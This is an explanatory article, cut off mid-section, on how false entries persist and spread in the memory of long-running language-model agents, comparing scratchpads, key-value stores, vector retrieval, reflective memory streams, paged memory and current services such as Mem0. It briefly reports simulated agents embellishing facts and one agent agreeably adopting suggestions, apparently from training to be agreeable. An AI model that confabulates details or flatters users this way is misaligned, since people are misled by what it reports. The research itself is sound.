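# How errors spread in the memory of long-running AI agents: a comparison of memory designs

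## What agent memory is and how a false entry can spread

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model act as well as write. The program shows the model a goal and the current situation, and the model picks an action, such as running a command, searching the web or moving a character in a game. The program carries out the action and shows the model the result, and the cycle repeats. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) splits each cycle into steps in which the agent reasons, acts, perceives what its action did, and then updates its memory with the action and the observation.

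Agent memory is text that the agent saves at one point in a run and reads again later. The model's parameters usually stay fixed during the run, so this text holds whatever the agent learns, including anything it gets wrong.

### Why agents keep notes

A language model's context window is all the text it can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, according to *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, a current model. That is about 2,500 pages at the company's rate of about 500 pages per 200,000 tokens.

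An agent can fill its context window quickly. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a tutorial from Anthropic, sets up an agent that compares the organisms biologists use to study ageing. The agent has to read eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each, nearly 330,000 in all. A million-token window would hold them, but a model recalls less accurately as its window fills, an effect engineers call context rot. The next session also starts with an empty window. If the agent worked out in its first session that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate, at four to six months, it must work this out again in the second unless it wrote the finding down.

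He describes three remedies. Compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary, and the run continues from there. Clearing drops old tool results that the agent can fetch again. Note-taking lets the agent view, create, edit and delete files outside the context window. Compaction and note-taking matter most for the spread of errors, because after either one the model reads its own account of what the tool returned or the user typed instead of the original.

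This closes a loop. Even inside a single conversation, each response becomes part of the input for the next turn. Stored notes stretch the same loop over days or weeks. As Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, put it, "its output becomes its input". Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the loop as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

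$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\; x_t,\; a_t,\; o_t,\; r_t)$$

At step *t*, the agent receives an input *x*, reads the relevant part *R* of its memory *M*, and chooses an action *a* based on both and on its goals *g*, where π is the model's way of choosing. The operation *U* then updates the memory using the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward *r*. Because memory influences the action and the action influences the next state of memory, a false entry can cause an action whose result is then stored. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

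### Four stages and three kinds of entry

An entry passes through four stages, which *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) defines for assistants that remember conversations containing images. *Write* turns a piece of experience into an entry. *Update* adds the entry to the store and may merge it with an older entry about the same thing. *Retrieve* selects entries and brings them back into the context window. The paper calls the last stage *Answer* because its system answers questions, but *use* is a broader term, since many agents also buy, build or walk based on what they read.

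By their definition, a stage is at fault when a needed fact goes in and does not come out. In an example from *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a conversation contains the fact that Alice graduated in 2012. If the agent records 2015, the fault lies in writing. If it records 2012 but loses the year while merging two entries about Alice, the fault lies in updating. If the store holds the right entry but the search returns something else, the fault lies in retrieval. If the agent retrieves 2012 and still gives the wrong year, the fault lies in use. The user sees the same wrong answer in all four cases, but faulty writing and updating damage the store, while faulty retrieval and use leave it intact until the agent records its wrong answer.

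Entries also differ in how much of the model's own judgement they contain. An episodic record describes one episode in close to its original form, for example that the user corrected the format of a date on 5 January. A fact is a statement detached from any episode. In Du's example, after three such corrections the agent stores that the user prefers the day before the month. A lesson is a general rule or piece of advice about how to act, drawn from one or more episodes. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) labels the corresponding kinds of memory *what happened*, *what is known* and *how to act*, although the last also includes stored program code.

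The distinction between records and lessons matters because a lesson can be wrong even when every episode behind it is right. Drawing a lesson means deciding which details mattered and when the pattern holds, and in practice the model makes those decisions. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, base their analysis on this difference between observed records and inferred guidance. They caution that a log shows what the agent did and what explanation it gave, but not whether either was correct. Still, an agent that keeps the log can use it to check the lesson or draw it again, which is impossible if it keeps only the lesson. However, keeping everything produces a history that grows without limit and is hard to apply to new tasks. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) raises this objection, even though its experiments favour keeping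 episodes.

### Where false entries come from

Some false entries begin as misreadings. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the assistant files a picture of a wallflower under "frangipani". When the user later asks for photos of frangipani, it retrieves that entry and returns the wallflower. *TrackMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for conversations about finance, lists similar errors: a missed figure, a wrong company or person, and two quantities merged into one slot. Each error stays in memory until a later session revises it.

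The model may also invent a detail that its source does not contain. Zhang and Li argue that most memory software can't distinguish the invented year in their Alice example from the true one. Both years are equally relevant to questions about Alice, equally recent and equally new, so a filter that ranks entries by those qualities can't separate them, and only a comparison with the source can.

A wrong inference is harder to catch, because the observations behind it may all be accurate. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues left agents alone for thirty hours on a small simulated island with a few objects and no task. One agent noticed that a ring flew farther than other objects and concluded that its shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage. The simulation has no aerodynamics, and the agent had compared unlike measurements. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*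 (2026), an agent's memory tied the operation of doubling to the word "Tuesday". On a problem whose answer was 61, the agent recognized on its own that 61 was correct, but doubled it anyway and answered 122.

Finally, an entry can be true when the agent writes it and become false later. For example, a note on how to call a piece of software becomes wrong if the supplier changes the interface. Researchers call such a change a knowledge update when it should replace what memory held before. Checking the entry against its original source won't reveal the error, because the two still agree. The agent needs to make a new observation and trust it over the note.

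All these errors arise in the agent's own work or from changes in the world, unlike text that an attacker plants in a store to steer the agent. Lin and colleagues note that agents tend to treat their memory as accurate without checking it, which makes these errors dangerous.

### Three things that can happen next

In the simplest case, a false entry stays unchanged and the agent retrieves it whenever the topic comes up. Better search does not help, and may make this worse, because the entry is relevant to the topic. One of the island agents had a note saying that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It was among the weakest tower builders in its group. When Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of that belief from its files and ran it again, it built significantly taller towers. The belief had probably lasted because an agent that has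 stopped placing blocks seldom collects evidence that placing works. An agent can also write down conclusions it drew from a false entry, which adds similar entries to the store. In an append-only store, where nothing is deleted, the only remedy is to outnumber them with true entries.

In the second outcome, the entry goes into a summary or a lesson and loses the wording that might have shown it was false. Rewriting tends to drop rare details first. Du imagines an assistant that handles fifty exchanges a day and summarizes as it goes. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly may survive the first summary but be gone by the third. The same process can remove the "perhaps" from a doubtful claim, or keep a conclusion and drop the observation that contradicted it. Lessons can also spread errors through what Wang and colleagues call error reproduction. A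 faulty lesson shapes what the agent does, the log of that behaviour goes into memory, and the model draws a new lesson with the same fault from the log. After that, deleting the first lesson leaves the new one in memory.

The third outcome is silent correction, in which the false entry disappears or becomes true again without any step that identified it as false. Jiang and colleagues observed that a merge with a later record can restore the right fact because the later record happens to contain it. An agent on the island, by contrast, corrected an error openly. It had recorded as fact that a rock could not be placed, then tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and noted that the rock could be placed after all. Silent correction leaves no such trace, so neither the agent nor its operator learns that anything was wrong.

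Repairing a false entry is also better than losing it. *StateWise* (2026) compares 150 cases in which one record was correct, corrupted or absent and everything else was the same. Removing the corrupted record reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed for the task. A memory that drops entries at random will also lose true ones.

### How long an error lasts and how much it does

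Persistence is how long an error stays in the store. Influence is how often, and how strongly, it changes what the agent says or does. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show why one cannot be inferred from the other. They planted one error in the third turn of each fifteen-turn conversation and followed it through the remaining twelve. At each turn they checked whether the memory still held the error, whether the assistant's ordinary reply contained it, whether a direct question brought it out, and whether the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

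One turn after the error, ordinary replies contained it more often than in a matched clean conversation, by 58 percentage points for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and by 64 points for another, OLMo3-7B-Instruct. After twelve turns, the gaps had shrunk to 4 and 7 points, partly because the conversation had moved on and nobody was asking about that fact. The error lasted longer in the memory and in answers to direct questions, which someone reading only the ordinary replies would have missed.

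The opposite mistake is to treat the number of false entries as a measure of harm. Xiao and colleagues also tested two kinds of memory. The error faded when the model continually rewrote a running memory, but stayed at a high level throughout when the program kept each exchange as a separate entry. Nothing in the second design removes entries, so the error was almost certain to persist there, and its persistence is little evidence of how often the agent will retrieve the entry or believe it.

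A false entry can also affect answers after it has been removed from memory. A user who receives a wrong answer may base the next question on it, which keeps the error in the conversation. When Xiao and colleagues restored the memory to its clean state but left the conversation unchanged, the remaining effect of the error fell by 70 percent. When they restored both, it fell by 98 percent.

For agents that act, *The Compliance Trap* (2026) measures influence directly. It pairs each run with another that starts from the same situation but has no memory. The comparison shows whether a retrieved entry changes the first action it could affect, whether that change carries into later steps, and whether the agent recovers. An entry that the agent reads repeatedly but ignores would show no influence on any of these measures, however long it stayed in the store.

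### What each kind of evidence can show

Design analysis means studying how a system works to identify the paths an error could take. For example, if a program never deletes anything, we can tell without an experiment that a false entry will stay in memory. Design analysis alone does not show how often the agent will retrieve the entry or whether it will act on it.

A mathematical model can follow the loop for longer than anyone could afford to run it, and can show which quantities the outcome depends on. Its results rest on its assumptions, above all about how the agent searches its store. Chen and colleagues, who combine such a model with experiments on artificial worlds, say explicitly that they make no claim about how common the problem is in deployed systems.

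In experiments with planted errors, the researcher knows what is false and when it entered the memory. These experiments need a careful control, because any change to a memory alters the model's later outputs somewhat. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran each memory edit twice, once with the error and once with the same sentences reordered, and attributed only the difference between the two runs to the error. They planted one error at a time, so their results don't show how several errors interact. Experiments of this kind also can't measure how often agents make such errors unprompted.

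Benchmarks test many systems on the same questions with known answers, so they are the best source for comparing products. Xiao and colleagues object that benchmarks mostly score the final answer or overall task success, and a final answer does not show which stage failed. The answer can even be correct when the memory store contains something false.

In a simulation, the agent makes its own mistakes, and the researcher can still return it to an earlier state. Cloos and colleagues started thirteen agents from an identical island and could later rerun one of them with a single belief removed from its notes. However, simulated worlds are small, and theirs reset every hour. In field runs, an agent keeps a real shop or plays a commercial game in public for weeks. These runs include errors that researchers didn't think to plant and consequences they couldn't simulate. Researchers seldom have a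 second copy of the agent without the error, so they usually have to work out what caused what by reading the logs.

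## Five memory designs and the path of one false entry

Every memory system has rules for writing, updating, retrieving and deleting entries. From these rules, we can work out where a single false entry could go, though experiments still have to test these predictions. Five designs cover most of what agents use: the scratchpad, the key-value store, vector retrieval, the reflective memory stream and paged memory. Some game-playing agents also keep libraries of code, which they can test by running the code.

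In this invented example, an agent runs a small shop. At nine on Monday morning it rereads a supplier's email, which gives Monday as the expected arrival date for order 17, and writes "Order 17 has arrived." The goods are still in transit and don't reach the stockroom until nine on Wednesday, when the agent writes a second entry, "Received order 17 on Wednesday: 40 cans, two dented." Language models made this kind of mistake in *Vending-Bench* (2025), where Backlund and Petersson had them run a simulated vending machine. Several models assumed that an order had arrived as soon as its expected date came, although the goods might not come until later that day.

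For two days the entry is false and nothing else in memory contradicts it. On Wednesday the goods reach the stockroom, so "order 17 has arrived" becomes true, but the entry's Monday date is still wrong. An agent that relies on the entry on Thursday will be right about its stock but wrong about how long the supplier takes to deliver, which it needs to know for the next order.

The agent may also have drawn a false conclusion from the false entry. Suppose it tried to restock the shelves on Tuesday, failed because there were no cans, and wrote "Order 17 has arrived, but the restocking tool is broken." The delivery on Wednesday doesn't make it true that the tool is broken. We therefore follow both the Monday entry and the Tuesday conclusion through each design. The test is on Thursday at nine, when the agent consults its memory to find out when order 17 arrived.

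### The scratchpad

A scratchpad is a single running text that the agent adds lines to and later reads either in full or not at all. It has no search, so entries aren't ranked. Lines stay unless the agent removes them, which it can do if the program gives it a tool for that. The shop agent in *Vending-Bench* had a scratchpad, a key-value store and a vector database, and could read, write and delete in each.

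On Tuesday, an agent that reads its pad finds the false line and nothing that contradicts it. On Thursday, it finds all three lines in the order it wrote them. It is then well placed to notice the error, because the Wednesday line, which has a date and a count of cans, conflicts with the Monday line. The lines also show that the restocking failed before the goods came, which explains the failure without a broken tool. But the design doesn't make the agent cross out the earlier lines. The pad also keeps growing, so reading it takes up more and more of the context window. If the agent shortens the pad by rewriting it, the pad becomes a summary and can lose the details that exposed the error.

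The agent may also never read the pad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most successful model in *Vending-Bench*, wrote a long summary of sales and stock to its scratchpad every day but never retrieved it. Entries in such a pad can have little effect, whether true or false, although Backlund and Petersson suggest that the act of writing may have helped the model to reason. The model worked from the last 30,000 tokens of its history, where a false statement could still influence it until newer text pushed it out.

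The person who played the same game for comparison used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, which seldom change. An order's status changes within days, so it is riskier to record where nothing prompts the agent to revise it.

### The key-value store

In a key-value store, the agent retrieves each entry by its exact name, called the key. Writing to an existing key replaces the old value. Suppose the agent wrongly stores "arrived" under the key `order_17_status` on Monday. If it stores "received Wednesday, 40 cans" under the same key two days later, the false value is gone. This is a silent correction, because no step identified the value as false.

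If the agent instead uses the key `order_17_delivery` on Wednesday, the store keeps both values, and Thursday's answer depends on which key the agent looks up. If it looks up `order_17_status`, it gets "arrived" and no sign that a second entry exists. This is worse than reading a scratchpad, where it would see both lines. Whether the error survives therefore depends on whether the agent names keys consistently, perhaps weeks apart and after the conversation in which it chose the first name has left its context window.

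Overwriting can also replace a true value with a false one, because the store keeps only the latest value. If the agent rereads an old shipping notice on Thursday and writes "in transit" to `order_17_status`, the true value is lost and the agent can't compare the two. Correcting the order's status also doesn't change the conclusion from Tuesday, which is stored under its own key, perhaps `restocking_tool`.

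Some toolsets make silent replacement harder. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), which trains agents to manage a memory bank of titled entries, adding an entry fails if its title already exists, and updating one fails if its title does not. On Wednesday, an agent that tries to add an entry under the old title gets an error message, so it learns that memory already holds something on the subject. It can still add an entry under a new title without warning. The agent can list or filter the titles to look for near-duplicates before it writes, but it may not think to do so.

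### Vector retrieval

Vector retrieval lets an agent search by meaning, so it doesn't have to remember a name. When the agent writes an entry, a separate model turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. To search, the program turns the question into an embedding *q* as well and compares it with the embedding *e* of every entry. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

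$$\cos(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{|q|\,|e|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the lengths of the two lists, so that only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The program then returns the *k* entries with the highest scores, which is called top-*k* selection.

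Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show what can happen to order 17. Let the first number stand for "about order 17", the second for "about an arrival", and the third for everything else in the text. The question "When did order 17 arrive?" becomes (1, 1, 0). With invented embeddings for four entries, the scores are:

| Entry | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
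|---|---|---|
| Monday: "Order 17 has arrived." | (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Tuesday: "Order 17 has arrived, but the restocking tool is broken." | (1, 1, 0.5) | 0.94 |
| Wednesday: "Received order 17 on Wednesday: 40 cans, two dented." | (1, 1, 1) | 0.82 |
| Last week: "Order 16 has arrived." | (0, 1, 0) | 0.71 |

If the program returns one entry, the agent gets the false one. If it returns two, the agent gets the false entry and the conclusion built on it, which seem to confirm each other. The true entry appears only when *k* is three or more, and then the other two contradict it. It ranks lower because the added details about the cans and the dents make its embedding less similar to that of the short question. If it were worded "Order 17 arrived on Wednesday", it would score about as high as the Monday entry. The score doesn't take into account whether an entry is true or when it was written.

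A larger *k* makes the search less likely to miss the true entry. With *k* = 10, a common default, the search misses it only when ten other entries score higher. That is unlikely in a new shop but becomes more likely after a few hundred orders, because entries such as "Order 17 has arrived" and "Order 18 has arrived" differ by only one digit and may have nearly identical embeddings.

The simplest vector stores only add entries, and the agent has to delete old ones itself. *Uni-Mem* (2026) describes a tool that can also revise them. It replaces an entry's text and embedding but keeps its ID. The tool's instructions limit it to explicit corrections of the same fact, while new facts go into new records. On Wednesday the agent would have to find the Monday entry and decide that the delivery corrects it rather than adding a new fact. If the agent gets both steps right, the revision completely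 overwrites the false entry. The Tuesday entry stays unless the agent finds and corrects it too.

Xiao and colleagues saw planted errors persist in a store with a simpler search. It returned the three entries that shared the most words with the question and used recency only to break ties. The errors faded in their other memory, which followed MemoryBank, a design that also forgets entries according to their age and importance.

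### The reflective memory stream

The reflective memory stream adds time and importance as search criteria, and lets the agent write conclusions back into its own memory. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the design, which ran in 25 agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a stream of plain-language entries that record what happened, when the program created the entry, and when the agent last retrieved it. Most entries are observations, such as seeing an empty refrigerator, but the stream also holds plans and conclusions. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) classifies this design as an append-only log, and Park and colleagues describe no step that corrects or removes an entry.

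When an agent needs its memory, the program scores every entry:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the agent last retrieved the entry, so it halves in a little under six days. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns when the program creates the entry. In Smallville, cleaning up a room got a 2 and asking someone out on a date got an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry and the current situation. The program rescales each of the three so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, then adds them, since all the weights α are 1. It puts as many of the highest-scoring entries into the prompt as the context window can hold.

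For order 17, we reuse the similarities from the vector example and assume that the agent retrieved its stalest entry a week ago and its freshest just now. We also assume that similarities in the stream range from 0 to 1 and importance from 1 to 9, and that the Monday and Wednesday entries each have an importance of 5. The stalest entry, last retrieved 168 hours ago, has a recency of 0.431. The Monday entry is 72 hours old on Thursday, so if the agent has not retrieved it since, its recency is 0.697, which rescales to (0.697 − 0.431) / (1 − 0.431) = 0.47.

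| Entry, on Thursday at nine | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's false entry, never retrieved | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.97 |
| Monday's false entry, last retrieved on Wednesday at nine | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| Wednesday's true entry | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 2.12 |

The true entry ranks first if the agent has not retrieved the false Monday entry since writing it, because recency is measured from the last retrieval, not the day of writing. If the agent looked up the Monday entry on Wednesday, perhaps to check what the delivery was, the false entry is as recent as the true one and ranks first again. If the agent last retrieved it on Tuesday at nine, when it tried to restock, the two entries tie at 2.12. The rule therefore helps a correction outrank a false entry that the agent has stopped consulting, but not one that it consults every day, which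 is more harmful.

Ranking matters most when the context window is small, as it was in 2023. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lists a window of about 4,000 tokens for the first release of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the Smallville agents. That window could hold about 60 short messages. In a window of a million tokens, both entries would usually fit, and the outcome would depend on which one the model relied on.

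#### How the agent reflects

The agent reflects when the importance scores of its latest events add up to more than 150, which takes 31 events if they average 5. The Smallville agents reflected roughly two or three times a day. The program shows a language model the 100 most recent entries and asks for the three questions those entries could best answer, such as what a certain resident is passionate about. It searches the stream with each question, then asks the model to draw five insights from the results and cite the supporting statements by number. One insight was that a student, Klaus Mueller, is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". The program stores each insight as a new entry, called a reflection, with pointers to the entries it cites. A reflection can cite earlier reflections, so they form trees with observations at the bottom.

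Park and colleagues added the reflection step because agents judged poorly from observations alone. When Klaus was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose the neighbour he met most often, although they only ever passed each other in the dormitory. With reflections, he chose a fellow student who shared his interest in research.

The same step could turn the Tuesday failure into a general belief. Suppose the agent reflects at 9 p.m. on Tuesday and concludes that the restocking tool is unreliable, citing the Monday and Tuesday entries. A language model might well give this insight an importance of 8. By Thursday morning, its recency is 0.71 and its importance is 0.88 after rescaling. Even with a relevance of 0.50 to the question about order 17, it scores 2.09, almost as much as the true record of the delivery. It would score much higher for a question about restocking.

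When the goods arrive on Wednesday, the reflection stays as it is, because the agent has no rule for rechecking a reflection whose evidence turns out to be wrong. However, the reflection includes pointers to its evidence, and a program could use such pointers to find every conclusion that rests on the Monday entry. This would not be possible in a store that keeps conclusions without their sources.

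#### The errors that its authors saw

Park and colleagues interviewed the agents after two days of game time and found several kinds of memory error. Sometimes an agent failed to retrieve a relevant memory. Rajiv Patel, for example, had heard that another resident, Sam, was running for mayor, but answered that he hadn't been following the election closely. Another agent, Tom, retrieved only part of what he needed. He remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at her Valentine's Day party, but wasn't sure whether there was going to be a party. His memory stream held both this plan and the conversation in which he had heard about the party, but the search returned only the plan.

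The agents seldom invented whole events, but they did embellish. Isabella knew about Sam's candidacy but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a detail the language model supplied from its knowledge of the 18th-century economist. Park and colleagues checked 453 answers about whether one agent knew another and found that six, or 1.3 percent, were made up. All the agents who said they knew about the party or the candidacy had really heard about it.

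These errors arose when agents drew on their memory in interviews. Within the simulation, conversations enter the stream as observations, so an agent's embellishment in conversation could become an entry in both speakers' memories. In one result consistent with this, Isabella received many suggestions for her party that did not match her interests, rarely refused any, and later told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training to be agreeable was the cause.

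Two days is a short time for a false entry to spread. A hundred people ranked the agents' answers by how believable they were, not how accurate, so an agent that is confidently wrong about its restocking tool might still rank well. The full design came first, and agents without reflections came second.

Later simulations have kept the scoring formula and changed the weights. *UXAgent* (2025), whose agents act as test users of websites, multiplies each score by another weight for the type of memory, and lets different parts of the agent favour recent or relevant entries. Giving reflections a low weight would keep the belief about the restocking tool from displacing the record of the delivery, but it would also make correct reflections less likely to be retrieved.

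### Paged memory

MemGPT borrows an idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk so that programs seem to have more memory than they do. The context window takes the place of the fast memory, and Packer and colleagues divide it into three parts. The system instructions are fixed. The working context is a block of limited size for key facts, and it changes only when the agent calls an editing function. The message queue holds recent messages, warnings, and the agent's function calls with their results. It starts with a recursive summary of older messages that are no longer in the queue.

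Two stores lie outside the window. Recall storage is a database of all messages, which the program fills automatically. Archival storage holds texts of any length that the agent decides to save and documents that the operator loads. The agent can search both. According to Du, the agent's functions have names such as `core_memory_append` and `archival_memory_search`. The agent can call several functions in a row before it replies, so it can search for an old message, read it and then edit the working context.

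A program called the queue manager decides when messages leave the window. In a window of 8,000 tokens, with the settings that Packer and colleagues give as examples, it works like this:

1. At 70 percent, or 5,600 tokens, the program inserts a warning, so that the agent can save anything important.
2. At 100 percent, it removes messages amounting to half the window. That is 4,000 tokens, or about 80 messages of 50 tokens each.
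3. It has the language model write a new summary from the previous summary and the removed messages.

The removed messages remain in recall storage indefinitely, but the agent no longer sees them unless it searches.

On Monday, "Order 17 has arrived" goes into the message queue and recall storage. If the agent rates it as important, it also goes into the working context. That copy has the most influence because the model reads it at every step without a search. On Wednesday, the record of the delivery goes into the queue and recall storage. The agent may then replace the line in its working context, which corrects the error, or add a line, so that the context contains both statements. It may also leave the working context unchanged, in which case the false line stays there permanently, while the true message leaves the window the next time the queue fills up.

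The error can also spread separately through the summary. If the queue fills up on Tuesday night, the new summary can include the arrival of order 17 and the broken restocking tool, with nothing to contradict either. The language model then writes the next summary from that text and Wednesday's messages. It may use the delivery to correct the older statement, or it may keep both as events that happened.

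MemGPT can use recall storage to correct the false entry, which it couldn't do with a summary alone, because recall storage still contains the supplier's email and the delivery record in their original words. Packer and colleagues tested the value of such a record by asking questions about five earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1 percent correctly from a summary of those conversations, and 92.5 percent when it could search the full messages through MemGPT. But each question referred explicitly to an earlier conversation, which was a cue to search. There is no such cue for order 17, because the working context already seems to contain the answer. Du describes a related failure, "memory blindness", in which an agent has no indication that a fact exists in storage. An agent that does search may also stop too early. In a test with Wikipedia articles, MemGPT often stopped paging through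 its search results before it reached the end.

Letta, the successor to MemGPT, keeps this structure. Letta's *Base tools* lists functions that insert text into a memory block, replace specific text, or rewrite the whole block. The rewrite function, `memory_rethink`, could remove the false line and the conclusion about the restocking tool in one step, but it could also drop the true record. For archival memory, the list has one function that adds entries and one that searches them. An agent with only these tools can't delete a false entry from the archive.

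### What agents use in 2025 and 2026

Many current agents store memory in plain text files. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the programming agent Claude Code carries knowledge between sessions in CLAUDE.md files, which hold the user's instructions, and in notes that the model writes for itself. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* traces such files back to *Generative Agents* and treats them as a later form of the principle that an agent should manage its own memory.

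Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a version for developers, in which the model can view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a memory directory. It combines features of the scratchpad and the key-value store, since the model chooses a file by name and then reads its text. An automatic instruction tells the model to look at the directory first, which makes it less likely that notes go unread, as they did in *Vending-Bench*. But the model sees only file names and sizes until it opens a file, and if the file is longer than 16,000 characters, it sees only part of the text at first. It could therefore see the Monday line without the Wednesday line.

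To change a line, the model has to quote the old text exactly. If the quoted text occurs twice in the file, the edit fails, and the recommended error message lists the line numbers. This would help with order 17, because an attempt to correct one false line would reveal the other. But a copy in another file would remain, as would a conclusion in different words. For software projects, Anthropic also advises developers to have the agent mark a feature as complete only after a test of the whole feature. The shop's equivalent would be to record an arrival only after checking the stockroom, which would have kept the Monday entry out of memory.

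A-MEM (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) extends vector retrieval by letting new entries change old ones. It stores each experience as a note with the original text, the time, and keywords, tags and a description written by a language model. When a new note comes in, the program finds its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. The language model then chooses which of them to link to the new note and whether to rewrite their keywords, tags and descriptions. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the released code makes both choices in a single call to the model.

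With this design, the false entry can damage true ones. Suppose an older note says the supplier expects to deliver order 17 on Monday. When the Monday entry comes in, the model may change the description of that note to "a completed delivery". If the agent later deletes the false entry, the altered description stays. When the agent records the delivery on Wednesday, the model could also update the description of the Monday entry to mention the later date, but the entry's original text, "Order 17 has arrived", would remain beside it.

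Mem0, a widely available memory service, has completely changed how it handles corrections. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, in which a language model extracts facts from each new exchange and compares each fact with the ten most similar memories. It then chooses one of four operations: add the fact, update an existing memory with it, delete a memory that it contradicts, or do nothing. For order 17, the outcome depends on this choice. Deleting the Monday entry would correct the error once the new fact is in the store. An update might combine the two, although Jiang and colleagues point out that merging can leave a fact in a longer record that the search no longer finds. And since "order 17 has arrived" and "received order 17" mean nearly the same, the model might treat the new fact as a duplicate and store nothing, so the correct date would never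 enter memory. A second variant stores facts as a graph of relationships and marks outdated relationships as invalid instead of deleting them.

In April 2026 Mem0 stopped updating and deleting memories and began only adding them. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased key information and deletion sometimes removed facts that would have mattered later. If a user now moves from New York to San Francisco, both cities stay in memory, and the search has to rank the current one higher. The search combines similarity of meaning with keyword and name matches. Mem0 also offers "memory decay", which raises recently accessed memories in the ranking and lowers idle ones without deleting anything. Like the recency rule in Smallville, this could favour a false entry that the agent keeps consulting.

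Mem0 also changed which statements enter memory. According to *Platform*, its guide for existing customers, the old version often ignored the agent's statements, such as "I've booked your flight for March 3rd". The new version stores them with the same weight as the user's statements, so an assistant can remember what it has done. But "Order 17 has arrived" is also a statement by the agent, so the new version would give it the same weight as the supplier's messages.

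Keeping both versions suits facts that change, because the user really did live in New York. The Monday entry, however, was false from the start, because the goods had not arrived on Monday. An add-only memory can present the two entries as successive events, but Mem0 describes no way to mark one of them as having always been wrong. In the company's own results on BEAM, a benchmark with conversation histories of a million tokens, Mem0 scored 65.0 for knowledge updates but 35.7 for resolving contradictions, its lowest score in the ten categories.

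## A mathematical model of a store that is never pruned

Mem0's current design and the Smallville memory stream both keep every entry, so false entries are never removed and only their share of the store can change. Chen and colleagues worked out whether that share grows or shrinks when an agent keeps adding its own answers to such a store. They combined a mathematical model simple enough to check by hand with experiments in which language models ran the same loop. The loop resembles model collapse, the decline of language models trained on their own output, except that the model's parameters never change.

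### The loop and the copy probability

Each store in the main experiments concerns one question, such as the revenue of an invented company called Baldrix Holdings. It starts with ten entries. Some give the true figure, 68.91 million, and the others give a figure with one digit changed. At each step, the program shows the model eight entries drawn at random, asks the question, and adds the model's answer to the store as a new entry. The prompt never mentions that entries might be wrong. After 150 steps, the store holds 160 entries.

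Let *n* be the number of entries in the store, *k* the number the program retrieves at each step (here 8), and *f* the fraction of entries in the store that are false (the false share). The paper's introduction describes *n* as the number of entries retrieved, but its method and results only make sense if *n* is the size of the store.

The copy probability, written γ(φ), is the chance that the agent gives a false answer when a share φ of the retrieved entries is false. Chen and colleagues measured it, rather than fitting it to the results, by logging how many of the eight retrieved entries were false at each step and counting how often the answer was also false. The table gives the resulting percentages for five small models, each tested on 44 invented topics in stores that began with nine false entries out of ten. The last column counts the runs that ended with at least half the store false.

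| Model | 1 of 8 false | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Runs ending mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 30 of 44 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1% | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 31 of 44 |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% | 32 of 44 |
| Ministral 8B | 3% | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% | 36 of 44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% (2 cases) | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 44 of 44 |

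All five models nearly always ignored a single false entry among eight, and always repeated a falsehood when all eight entries were false. They differed in between. Gemma began giving false answers only when seven of the eight entries were false, while Qwen gave a false answer about half the time when four were false.

*Memory Contagion* (2026), which studies biased memories rather than false facts, also found that behaviour does not change in proportion to the contaminated share. Memories biased towards authority already had a measurable effect when they made up 20 percent of the store. The effect peaked at 80 percent and was weaker when every memory shared the bias, whereas the curves in the table keep rising to the end.

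### Which way the store drifts

Suppose the store has *n* entries and the agent adds one more. If the new answer is false, the false share rises by (1 − *f*)/(*n* + 1). If it is true, the share falls by *f*/(*n* + 1). On average, then, the share moves towards the rate at which the agent writes false answers. Chen and colleagues write this as a drift equation, using *n* in place of *n* + 1:

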